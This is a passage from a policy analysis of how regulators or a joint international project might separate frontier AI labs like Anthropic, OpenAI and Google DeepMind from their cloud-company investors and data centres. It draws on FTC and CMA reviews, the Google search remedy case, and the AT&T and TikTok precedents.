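A cloud company may argue that it must keep every site because the sites form one network. This objection is reasonable for ordinary cloud regions, where customers in different buildings share storage, login systems and long-distance fibre, and the company can move spare capacity between buildings. After a split, each side would need its own reserve of machines, and both might pay more for the same reliability.

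Project Rainier partly supports the argument. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that, unlike most large clusters, it spans three states. A buyer of the Indiana campus alone might lose fast connections to the other sites. But companies routinely lease long-distance fibre from one another, so Amazon could supply those connections to the buyer.

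Single-tenant sites are strong evidence against the general claim that data centres can't be separated from a cloud company's network. Anthropic and Fluidstack planned data centres in Texas and New York for Anthropic's work, and Anthropic's first dedicated facility began operating in 2026. At Abilene, a developer and its investors own the buildings, and one cloud company leases them. If Microsoft could rent a site intended for Oracle and OpenAI, that site must have been separable from Oracle's network.

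The outcome is harder to predict at a site that a cloud company has always run. Fluidstack's sites were separate from the start, whereas New Carlisle may rely on software that Amazon runs elsewhere for logins, repairs and scheduling. A regulator could ask Amazon to list these connections, then have it run part of the campus without them for a week. If a service failed, Amazon could keep providing it while the lab built a replacement. If everything kept working, Amazon could not use these connections as a reason to keep the site.

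## What have regulators and courts achieved when they tried to separate companies?

As far as the public record shows, no regulator or court had made a cloud company give up its stake in a frontier lab by December 2026. Authorities in the United States and Britain examined the largest partnerships between 2023 and 2025, and for a few months the US government sought a court order forcing Google to sell its shares in Anthropic. Governments have gone further with other kinds of companies. They broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Labs, and forced the sale of TikTok, whose success depended on an algorithm that ByteDance didn't want to sell.

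### What FTC staff could and couldn't establish

The FTC started its study of the AI partnerships in January 2024, using a power that lets it demand documents and written answers from companies without accusing them of anything. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied information until September of that year. By the time the FTC staff report came out in January 2025, Microsoft had publicly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

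Staff found several ways a partnership could help a cloud company compete with its own partner. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough. At least one planned to train its models on the outputs of its partner's models. Another described its partner lab as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need, which would help it design chips and data centres before its rivals did.

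The documents also suggest that the cloud companies risked less than the size of the deals implied. One company noted that it could resell the machines it had built, or use them itself, if its partner ran out of money. Smaller customers had more to lose from the shortage of chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU time.

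The study drew on evidence from only five companies, and staff didn't ask rivals or customers how the deals had affected them, so they couldn't measure any harm to competition. They also had to remove or disguise confidential details, so readers often can't tell which cloud company did what. The study is good evidence of what these contracts allowed in 2024, but a court would need much more evidence before it ordered anyone to sell shares.

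The report also came out three days before a change of president. Lina Khan said in the FTC press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Ferguson (2025) supported only part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and he replaced Khan as chair within days. By August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

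### Three British decisions and three different tests

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if two businesses "cease to be distinct", which doesn't require one to buy the other. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to act once a deal is complete and public.

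| Partnership | Date of decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies' share of supply was below 25% |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence but not de facto control |

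None of these decisions cleared a partnership of harming competition, because the authority never got as far as that question.

**Amazon.** The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, since Anthropic was too small for the answer to matter. CCIA, an industry association that includes large technology companies, had also argued that Anthropic was too small. CCIA (2024) wrote that the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors in foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs like Anthropic build.

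That reasoning would probably fail today. The turnover threshold is now £100 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's roughly $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The authority could not simply reopen the 2023 investment, but it could look at a new transaction that gave Amazon more influence.

The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* in the same case also discloses that Anthropic had to notify Amazon of a potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time. If that right survived Anthropic's stock-market listing, a joint international project that wanted to buy Anthropic might have to bid against Amazon, the lab's largest outside shareholder.

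**Google.** The CMA did decide the question of influence in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had non-voting shares, no board seat, and a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests could differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold Claude through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it concerned technical matters.

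Google's consultation rights came from a side letter, a private agreement alongside the main contracts. The companies first signed one in October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. A government that wants to separate a lab should demand every agreement between the lab and its investor, not just the investment and cloud contracts.

Since the decision, Anthropic has committed to a larger minimum spend with Google than with Amazon, and Google has guaranteed the rent on some of the buildings meant for Anthropic. A new review might reach the same result, because Anthropic still has several suppliers and Google still has no vote, but it would have to consider forms of dependence that barely existed in 2024.

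**Microsoft.** The third case was the closest. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. The authority examined whether Microsoft had in effect taken control of OpenAI.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events around Altman's dismissal and return without directing them. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and Altman's colleagues organised the petition that threatened mass resignations. But Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

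The evidence about ordinary business was less favorable to Microsoft. OpenAI first told the authority that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later changed its position and gave examples of how Microsoft used its power over things OpenAI needed. In early 2023, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. Officials concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of computing to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI.

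Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI stayed outside UK merger law for two reasons. First, Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw no reason to investigate. By 2023 it was too late to review that step, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control. Second, the companies relaxed Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025, and the CMA relied partly on that change when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

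Merger law is poorly suited to partnerships that grow through amendments. A company can buy a small stake in a young lab, become its only supplier, and gain influence before the lab is large enough for anyone to review the deal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it formally launched the inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day.

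The investigations may still have had some effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and a Reuters headline described the move as an attempt to stave off antitrust scrutiny. It is harder to credit regulators with the new computing terms of January 2025, because OpenAI had its own reasons to look beyond Azure, including its need for more machines.

Critics argued that government pressure to promote growth may have influenced the British authority's decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but the published reasoning doesn't depend on political pressure. Joel Bamford, who signed all three decisions, said the Microsoft partnership didn't qualify for review because control hadn't changed. National Technology News's *UK competition regulator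 drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* also reports that the authority stressed it had not ruled out competition concerns.

The companies argue that partnerships create competitors. Amazon told the Jersey Evening Post that its investment was helping "to spur entry and competition in generative AI" (*Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). Anthropic's growth supports this, since it probably couldn't have bought enough computing in 2023 without a large backer. But that doesn't show that Anthropic still needs the same backers, or that the terms had to be as strict as they were.

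### The attempt to make Google sell its Anthropic shares

The US Justice Department came closest to forcing a separation, in a case about internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) summarised that ruling as finding that these agreements had harmed competition for more than a decade. After the 2024 ruling, the Justice Department and a group of states had to propose remedies.

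Their first plan, in November 2024, would have banned Google from holding any interest in a company with a rival AI product that answers users' queries. Google would have had six months to sell such holdings, most obviously its stake in Anthropic. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) argued that chatbots were the most likely source of new competition for search, and that an investment by Google might weaken a rival's incentive to challenge it.

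Anthropic objected to the remedy, even though it was one of the Google competitors the remedy was meant to help. It argued in a court filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, that a "forced, expedited sale" could depress its value and make it harder to raise money. It also argued that weakening the company would increase the market power of its much larger rivals (Mintz, 2025).

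The government dropped the demand in March 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered since the first plan showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future investments instead.

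Anthropic also opposed requiring advance notice. In April, Mehta refused its request to give input on the remedies (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). In May, the company argued in another filing that advance notice would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). This claim is weaker than the one about a forced sale, because companies often have to notify regulators of large deals and many still go ahead.

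In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban all payments for distribution. He ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, let them use its search results, and stop making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app. A technical committee would help enforce the judgment. Google kept its Anthropic shares and bought roughly $20 billion more in 2026.

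Anthropic's listing makes a forced sale easier because Google wouldn't have to find private buyers for its shares. But at the offer price its stake was worth about $147 billion, more than one and a half times what the public paid for Anthropic's shares in the listing. Selling that much in six months would almost certainly push down the price. A court could instead allow several years and bar Google from using its rights in the meantime.

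The case also has a legal weakness as a model for separating labs. The government had proved that Google monopolised search, not that its stake in Anthropic had harmed anyone. An authority that wanted Google to sell its stake would have a better chance with a case about the partnership itself, based on evidence that Google had, for example, withheld chips from Anthropic's rivals or used Anthropic's secrets. The published evidence doesn't show that Google did either.

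A British inquiry into the cloud market provisionally found in January 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had strong positions in renting out accelerators. In July it recommended that the CMA consider using newer powers that let it set rules of conduct for Amazon and Microsoft without waiting for a merger. Such rules could make it cheaper for a lab to change suppliers, but they would not change the investors' stakes. So far, the companies' own negotiations have changed more than any of these cases. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology without being ordered to by a regulator or court.

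### AT&T: dividing a company by what each part does

The break-up of AT&T shows that a government can divide a company when it wins, or nearly wins, a case against the company's whole structure. AT&T owned most of America's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued in November 1974. AT&T settled seven years later, in January 1982, partway through the trial. The local telephone companies separated from it less than two years after that, on 1 January 1984.

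The settlement divided AT&T by function. AT&T had to give its 22 local companies, regrouped under seven regional owners, enough facilities, staff, systems and technical information to provide local service and connect calls to long-distance networks. It kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. Its workforce fell from about a million to about 373,000.

Many buildings and switches handled both local and long-distance calls. Ownership of a shared facility generally went to the side that used it most, and the other side could lease the part it needed. This rule would be useful for data centres because neither side would have to divide a building's cooling system or network. If a lab used less than half of a building, the cloud company would keep it and the lab would get a lease.

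**Research and patents.** AT&T also kept its patents, but it had to license them to the local companies, which could extend the rights to their suppliers. If suppliers hadn't had those rights, a local company might have been licensed to use a design but still had to buy the equipment from AT&T. A lab leaving Google would face a similar problem with TPU software, since a licence would be of limited use if the lab's contractors couldn't work with the code.

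Because Bell Labs stayed with AT&T, the seven regional companies needed another source of research. They set up Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), which they owned jointly and staffed partly with people from Bell Labs. As a transitional service, AT&T also had to give priority to the regional companies' orders for research, manufacturing and other support until September 1987, more than three and a half years after the split.

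A similar duty for Google would be far more valuable to a separated DeepMind than an ordinary cloud contract. If the lab's orders for TPUs had priority, a shortage would affect Google Search and customers such as Anthropic first. Alphabet would resist that, and Anthropic might too. AT&T could fairly easily make more of the equipment the local telephone companies asked for, whereas the supply of advanced chips depends on a few outside factories.

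The comparison with DeepMind is weaker in other ways. Telephone exchanges served particular towns and lasted for decades, so engineers could tell who used each one and expect that to stay the same. Google can reassign a cluster from one team to another within hours, and its chips may be out of date in five years. The local companies also had millions of customers paying regulated monthly bills, while DeepMind might start with no comparable income.

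The separation needed supervision for a long time. Until Congress replaced the system in 1996, the settlement barred the local companies from long-distance service and equipment manufacturing, and required them to ask the judge, Harold Greene, for permission to enter other markets. A joint project that left Google with a licence and kept buying Google's chips would probably face a similarly long list of disputes.

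### TikTok: a new owner with a licensed algorithm

The TikTok case more closely matches the problem of separating software that its former owner can copy. A US law of April 2024 required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of TikTok's US business or face a ban. The law also barred ByteDance and the US business from continuing to cooperate on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. ByteDance had until January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and the deal did not close until 22 January 2026.

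The new owner is a joint venture in which Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each have 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the law's limit of 20%, and other investors have the rest. The joint venture is responsible for US users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm. It retrains the algorithm, which it has reportedly licensed from ByteDance, on US users' data. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls, still handles advertising, e-commerce and the connections that let Americans see videos from abroad.

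Oracle owns 15% of the company, hosts its data and algorithm, and checks its software for security. These roles give it more ways to affect the business than its stake suggests. The deal was meant to end one owner's control, but it created a new strategic investor. A lab that left Google on similar terms, with Oracle as its part-owner and cloud host, would still have a cloud parent.

The arrangement shows that a government can accept a licence and a local copy when the parties can't agree to transfer the original. A competition authority might do the same with Gemini. But retraining a system that recommends videos is a much smaller task than training a frontier model, and the app's American users continually supply new data for it. A lab that had to replace its former parent's model would need billions of dollars' worth of computing.

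ByteDance also kept the original algorithm and can keep improving it for the rest of the world. The US government could accept this because it was concerned with who controlled the app and the data in America. The same arrangement would defeat the purpose of a joint project that wanted to be the only organisation with a frontier model.

TikTok's missed deadline is also discouraging. The law set a date for the sale and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but the sale took another year because the government chose not to enforce the ban. Shutting down an app that millions of people liked would have been unpopular. A government might be just as reluctant to cut off a lab whose models run in hospitals, banks and its own ministries, and the companies would know this when they negotiated.

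### Whole businesses and selected assets

*The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012*, a 2017 study by the agency, assessed how well 89 of its merger orders had worked. Most of the orders required merging companies to sell assets so that the merger wouldn't reduce competition. FTC staff examined 50 orders in detail through interviews and sales data. They used questionnaires for 15 in industries the agency knew well, such as supermarkets and hospitals, and mainly the agency's own records for 24 in the drug industry.

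In the 50 detailed cases, staff counted a remedy as successful if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it. More than 80% of the remedies succeeded, including some that took longer than planned. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded. When companies sold only selected assets, such as a product line with a few factories and contracts, about 70% succeeded. Some buyers of selected assets had trouble replacing support functions, or realized too late that they needed the seller's help for longer.

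These figures are not enough to predict that a sale of Anthropic would work, or that a carve-out of DeepMind would have about a 30% chance of failing. The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, the sample was small, and companies may have sold selected assets in markets where a divestiture was already less likely to succeed. Most of the businesses were also much simpler than a frontier lab.

The reason for the difference does apply to AI labs. An ongoing business already has managers, customers, records and suppliers that work together, while the buyer of selected assets has to find out what is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic are ongoing businesses, but Google DeepMind would be a very large package of selected assets.

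The study's definition of success was also narrower than the one that would apply to a joint project. If DeepMind became a separate company, rented all its chips from Google and competed well with OpenAI, FTC staff could reasonably count the separation as a success, but the states would own a lab that Google could still shut down.

### Keeping a lab healthy until the separation

A business can lose much of its value between the order to sell it and the sale, as its best staff leave, customers delay purchases, and the parent has little reason to invest in a future competitor. A hold-separate order is meant to prevent this. The parent still owns the business and must keep funding it, but an independent manager runs it, and staff on each side can't share confidential information. The FTC commonly uses these orders when a merger goes ahead before anyone has agreed to buy the business being sold.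 If a buyer is ready in advance, the parent can transfer the business within days, so it needs less protection.

An order for Google DeepMind would have to cover computing as well as money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google has a million TPUs and the lab uses 300,000. If the order only preserved the lab's current capacity, and Google added 500,000 TPUs the following year but gave the lab none, the lab's share would fall from 30% to 20% while its competitors kept growing. An order that guaranteed the lab 30% of the total would bring it to 450,000. The order should also cover the quality of the chips, since Google could otherwise keep the newest ones for itself.

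The ban on sharing information would be harder to apply. Kavukcuoglu runs DeepMind and is also Google's chief AI architect, so he would have to give up one of those jobs on the first day. Engineers who adapt Gemini for Search would need a rule about which weights and results they could still see. A rule strict enough to stop Google from copying everything useful before the sale might break Google's products.

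Authorities usually appoint a monitor to check compliance with such orders. The monitor is independent of both sides' management and reports to the agency or court, though the company often pays for the work. When the Department of Justice proposed a technical committee for the Google search case, it relied on the government's earlier case against Microsoft, in which an appeals court had found that a similar committee strengthened enforcement. Mehta accepted the committee but rejected the larger break-up.

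A monitor for an AI lab would need access to logs of who has copied the weights, how many chips each team gets and which staff have moved between the lab and the company it was separated from. Few people understand those systems well, and most of them work for a lab or a cloud company. Oracle, for example, has the skills to inspect TikTok but also earns money from it. A government could pay for its own inspectors and bar them from working for either company for a few years. This would cost little compared with what a large lab spends on computing in a day.

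The monitor would also have to oversee the transitional services after the sale, when the two sides have the least reason to cooperate. AT&T's successors could take a dispute over support to a judge who had worked on their case for years, but a lab whose training run has stopped can't wait months for a ruling. Its agreement would have to let someone order the former parent to restore the machines the same day, with the bill settled afterwards.

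## How could a joint international project obtain both the lab and its computing capacity?

Most published proposals for a joint international project describe the finished organisation but give little detail on how it would obtain existing labs and data centres. A project could buy a lab and keep renting the computers it uses, buy the lab together with some of its data centres, or take control of large-scale computing and leave the labs with their owners. All three options would need help from the cloud companies.

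### What the proposals provide for

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most exclusive plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be "the world's only advanced AI facility", perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its member states would order cloud companies to "prevent any training runs above a specific size within their national jurisdictions". Hausenloy and colleagues thought the companies could do this without new monitoring because they already track the size of the jobs they run. The plan leaves the machines with the cloud companies and relies on them to enforce the ban. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with models like the largest of 2023, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say whether it would get the weights from existing labs or train its own models.

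*Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, calls for "closed-off facilities, an isolated network" and security clearances. A cloud region that also serves banks and shops couldn't meet that standard, so MAGIC would need sites of its own.

Belfield (2025) proposed a more gradual route in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States and its allies would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster with help from cloud companies and labs, and train one model as a pilot. The project would "not seek to compete with these companies, but to partner with them". If the pilot went well, chip makers would sell their best chips to the project "preferentially (or even at some point exclusively)", and the project would later pass them on to licensed companies. Governments wouldn't ban private labs from training frontier models,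 but the labs would eventually lack the chips to do it alone.

Belfield's route doesn't require buying any data centres, but it covers only chips that companies buy from others. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so the states would have to control how many of these the two companies order from chip factories. The cloud companies would keep the chips they already had, which could support rival models for several years.

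European plans usually start with a new institution. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank CFG, is modelled by name on the physics laboratory that European states run together. It budgets €30 billion to €35 billion for three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Data-centre companies would help fund and build these, but companies would have a role in governance only "in an advisory rather than executive capacity". The institution would license its closed models to trusted companies and rent out spare computing capacity. It would hire its own researchers, which avoids separating an existing lab, but it would start far behind the leading labs. At July 2026 exchange rates and Epoch AI's typical building cost, €25 billion would pay for about 0.65 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, while Anthropic alone expected to have about 5 gigawatts in 2026.

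Europe's first real attempt is much smaller. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private money to create a new lab. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion of initial funding and a start in the second quarter of 2027. For comparison, Anthropic spent about €1 billion every three weeks in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research.

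The most detailed provisions are in a draft treaty, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, modelled it on Intelsat, through which governments built the first global satellite communications network. The project, called "Intelsat for AGI", would contract one or more companies to develop AGI, possibly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Members would need the project's permission to train any model above a set size.

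Intelsat is a clearer model for infrastructure than the draft treaty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes it as an organisation founded to establish and own its network. The draft treaty specifies where the project's data centres would be, but not who would own or operate them. It also has no provision for a contractor's existing obligations. If OpenAI won the contract, it would still have its shareholders, its cloud commitments and its licensing agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft might claim a right to the project's models because OpenAI had developed them. The treaty's provision that the project owns the models wouldn't bind Microsoft unless national laws put it into effect.

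*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's proposal, suggests paying labs for their staff and technology through "revenue shares and long-term procurement agreements". This would make the labs easier to recruit, but the project would have to share its income with them and keep buying from them for years.

### Taking the lab and renting its machines

A project that bought Anthropic and kept its cloud contracts could continue the lab's work from the first day. Staff at Amazon or Google could stop that work within minutes, though that would breach a contract. If the US government fell out with its partners in the project, it could also order American cloud providers to stop serving the project.

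The hosts would also have the best opportunity to copy the models, even with confidential computing.

The cloud companies could still build almost any AI system alone. Google would have Gemini, and Microsoft would have both its own models and OpenAI's. The cloud companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and the project would add to their income. This design would suit states that wanted a frontier lab of their own and could accept private competitors, but it would not give them sole control of the most capable models.

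### Taking the lab and its dedicated sites

If the project also bought Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, which only Anthropic uses, Amazon's staff could no longer switch off the machines, but the local utility and the US authorities still could. Amazon could also slow the work by withholding spare parts and software fixes, though this would probably take months to have an effect.

The project's own staff would become the people most likely to copy new models. Former hosts would have no access to the new models, though they might still hold older copies that auditors had missed.

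Amazon would lose about a gigawatt of capacity but could use the proceeds to replace much of it. The campus might be worth roughly $28 billion after two years, which would be enough for Amazon to build about 0.64 gigawatts somewhere else. The states would therefore be helping to pay for a competitor's next site unless they also limited what Amazon could train there.

The campus would be too small for Anthropic's current work. It provides about a fifth of the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026. Because most of Anthropic's computing bill is for research, the project would have to rent more machines, buy other sites or do less research even if it stopped serving customers.

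### Controlling the machines and leaving the labs

The states could leave every lab with its current owners but require the project's permission for large training runs. A cloud company would report each planned run, and the project would approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Inspectors would compare the reports with power use and the machines' records. In a stronger version, the project would also own the newest chips, as Belfield suggests.

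The size limit would largely determine what the companies could still build alone. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> calculations per training run, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed, according to Belfield. Forethought suggests 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times more. A one-gigawatt site with a million Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations per second, would reach the lower limit in about 42 minutes and the higher one in about 29 days.

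Companies could train any model below the limit, and better methods would make those models more capable every year. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time, but a lower limit would cover many more companies and require many more inspectors. Companies might also divide a large job into several smaller ones, so inspectors would have to check whether one run continued another.

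Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes a partly centralised version. The central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would preserve some competition, but many organisations would hold copies of very capable models.

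Under any of these versions, the project could stop a lab's large runs only if the cloud company obeyed or the project's own staff operated the computers. The labs could also stop useful work by refusing to cooperate, because their employees would still do the research. But only this design directly limits what Google, Microsoft and Amazon can build without the project.

### How the designs apply to each lab

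The table names the tie that would probably be hardest to deal with in each case.

| Lab | Take the lab, rent the machines | Take the lab and its sites | Control the machines, leave the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's licence through 2032, because Microsoft would also be a landlord | Oracle's chips and long lease at Abilene, and the lenders' claims on the buildings | Contracts with many suppliers, all of which would have to follow the same rules |
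| Anthropic | At least $231 billion of spending promised to Google and Amazon | New Carlisle's dependence on Amazon's chips and software | Google's and Amazon's power to keep new chips of their own design |
| Google DeepMind | Google's copy of Gemini and its knowledge of how to train a successor | Clusters that the lab shares with Google's other teams | Google's ownership of both the lab and the machines, which makes research hard to tell from product work |

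Anthropic is the best candidate for a purchase that includes a site, because it is the only user of the New Carlisle site. Buying OpenAI would be easier than providing it with machines. At Abilene, the states would have to negotiate with Oracle, the buildings' owners and their lenders, and reach a separate agreement with Microsoft about the licence.

For Google DeepMind, controlling large training runs makes more sense than buying the lab, because Google could build a second one after the sale. The states could also combine these approaches, for example by buying Anthropic along with the New Carlisle data center and requiring every other company to get permission for large runs.

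### From agreement to independent operation

The table gives a possible sequence for Anthropic and New Carlisle. "Yes" marks the steps that only a cloud company can perform.

| Step | What happens | Only a cloud company? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The states agree on money, votes and limits on private training | No |
| 2 | Anthropic gives the states every contract and side letter | No |
| 3 | Amazon and Google promise to keep supplying Anthropic, and Amazon gives up any right to make a counteroffer | **Yes** |
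| 4 | US authorities approve the foreign states' role | No |
| 5 | The founders transfer their controlling share, the Long-Term Benefit Trust accepts a new role and other shareholders sell | No |
| 6 | Amazon and Google exchange their shares and notes for fixed payments | **Yes** |
| 7 | Amazon runs New Carlisle for a week without the rest of its cloud and fixes whatever fails | **Yes** |
| 8 | Amazon transfers the campus, licenses the Trainium software and promises parts and new chips | **Yes** |
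| 9 | The project's operators work beside Amazon's, then take over and change all the encryption keys | Partly, because Amazon must train them |
| 10 | Anthropic starts its next major model at the campus | No |
| 11 | Amazon, Google and the other hosts delete their remaining copies, and auditors check | **Yes** |
| 12 | The project trains and runs models for a month with all connections to Amazon switched off | No |

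The US government could compel some of the marked steps by law. For example, it could order Amazon to sell the campus, with compensation. It would be much harder to make Amazon's engineers explain a compiler well, or to make the company give the project a fair place in the queue for new chips. The project should therefore hold back part of the price until it has passed the test in step 12. Withholding $8 billion of a $28 billion price would give Amazon good reason to fix the last problems quickly.

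The states should settle the terms of steps 7, 8 and 11 before step 6, even though the work itself comes later. Their bargaining power would be greatest then, while Amazon and Google were still waiting to learn what they would get for their shares.

The sequence would probably take at least two years. TikTok's sale took 21 months from the passage of the law, even though the new owner could keep using much of ByteDance's technology. The project would need an agreement on day-to-day control during that time, because the states would own the lab while Amazon still ran the machines.

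### Several countries, mostly American landlords

Forethought would spread the project's sites among nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential chipmaking equipment or materials. Spreading out the sites would protect the project from losing everything in one country, but it might slow the project down. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate locations. The project could avoid most of this delay by using each site for a different model or for different experiments.

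The draft treaty also leaves unclear which sites each government's kill switch would stop. If each of the nine governments could stop every site, a newly elected government in one country could halt the whole project. If each could stop only the sites on its own territory, the US government could stop half the computing. A government could also shut down a data centre on its territory by sending police, without using a kill switch.

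Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them so that at least six of the nine founding members would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect stored copies, but people with enough access to an American site might still copy the weights of a running model.

Under the draft, the United States would have 52% of the equity and could decide most questions alone, which Forethought considers necessary for speed and American support. Major decisions, including which lab gets the contract, would need a two-thirds majority. The draft does not list the choice of a cloud company as a major decision, so the United States could apparently make that choice alone.

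The US share of the votes could also rise above two-thirds. Companies could buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for later members, but they would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which guards against this, but the draft treaty text omits that condition, and states that joined would want it restored.

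A site in Germany or Japan would probably use American-designed chips. A future US government could extend its export controls to those countries or delay spare parts and software updates. The partners would have some power to respond, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. But if both sides used these powers, the project would run short of chips. The treaty should give standing permission to export chips, parts and updates to the project, and require at least a year's notice before any member could withdraw it.

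Foreign staff could need permission too, because US export law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A Polish engineer at New Carlisle, for example, might need a licence that an American colleague wouldn't.

**Foreign shareholders.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and the president can block them. The committee would almost certainly review a purchase by a group of governments unless Congress exempted it. Foreign investors who already own part of a lab, such as Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI and Singapore's GIC in Anthropic, would expect the same price as American investors. Some could have claims under investment treaties if a government forced them to sell too cheaply.

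Forethought's draft would let companies worth more than $1 trillion buy shares in the project. Amazon could therefore exchange its stake in Anthropic for a share of the project's profits. That would save the states cash, but it would make one of the project's main suppliers a strategic investor again.

Some partners may refuse to depend on American cloud companies even if the contract is good. In June 2026 a European Commission report warned that dependence on hyperscalers carries "risks to service continuity, endangering operational autonomy" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The EU is offering €10 billion towards seven large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. At Epoch AI's usual cost, €30 billion would build about 0.8 gigawatts, so all seven together would be smaller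 than New Carlisle.

A project could still protect itself against a complete shutdown by keeping its most important research at European sites and using American sites for the largest training runs. The states could also make the American sites less dependent on their landlord. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that CERN has the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation under its founding convention. Similar immunity could keep local courts and police out of the project's data centres. It wouldn't secure their electricity supply, so the project might also want its own power plant or a guarantee from the host state.

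### Would supervision and ring-fencing be enough?

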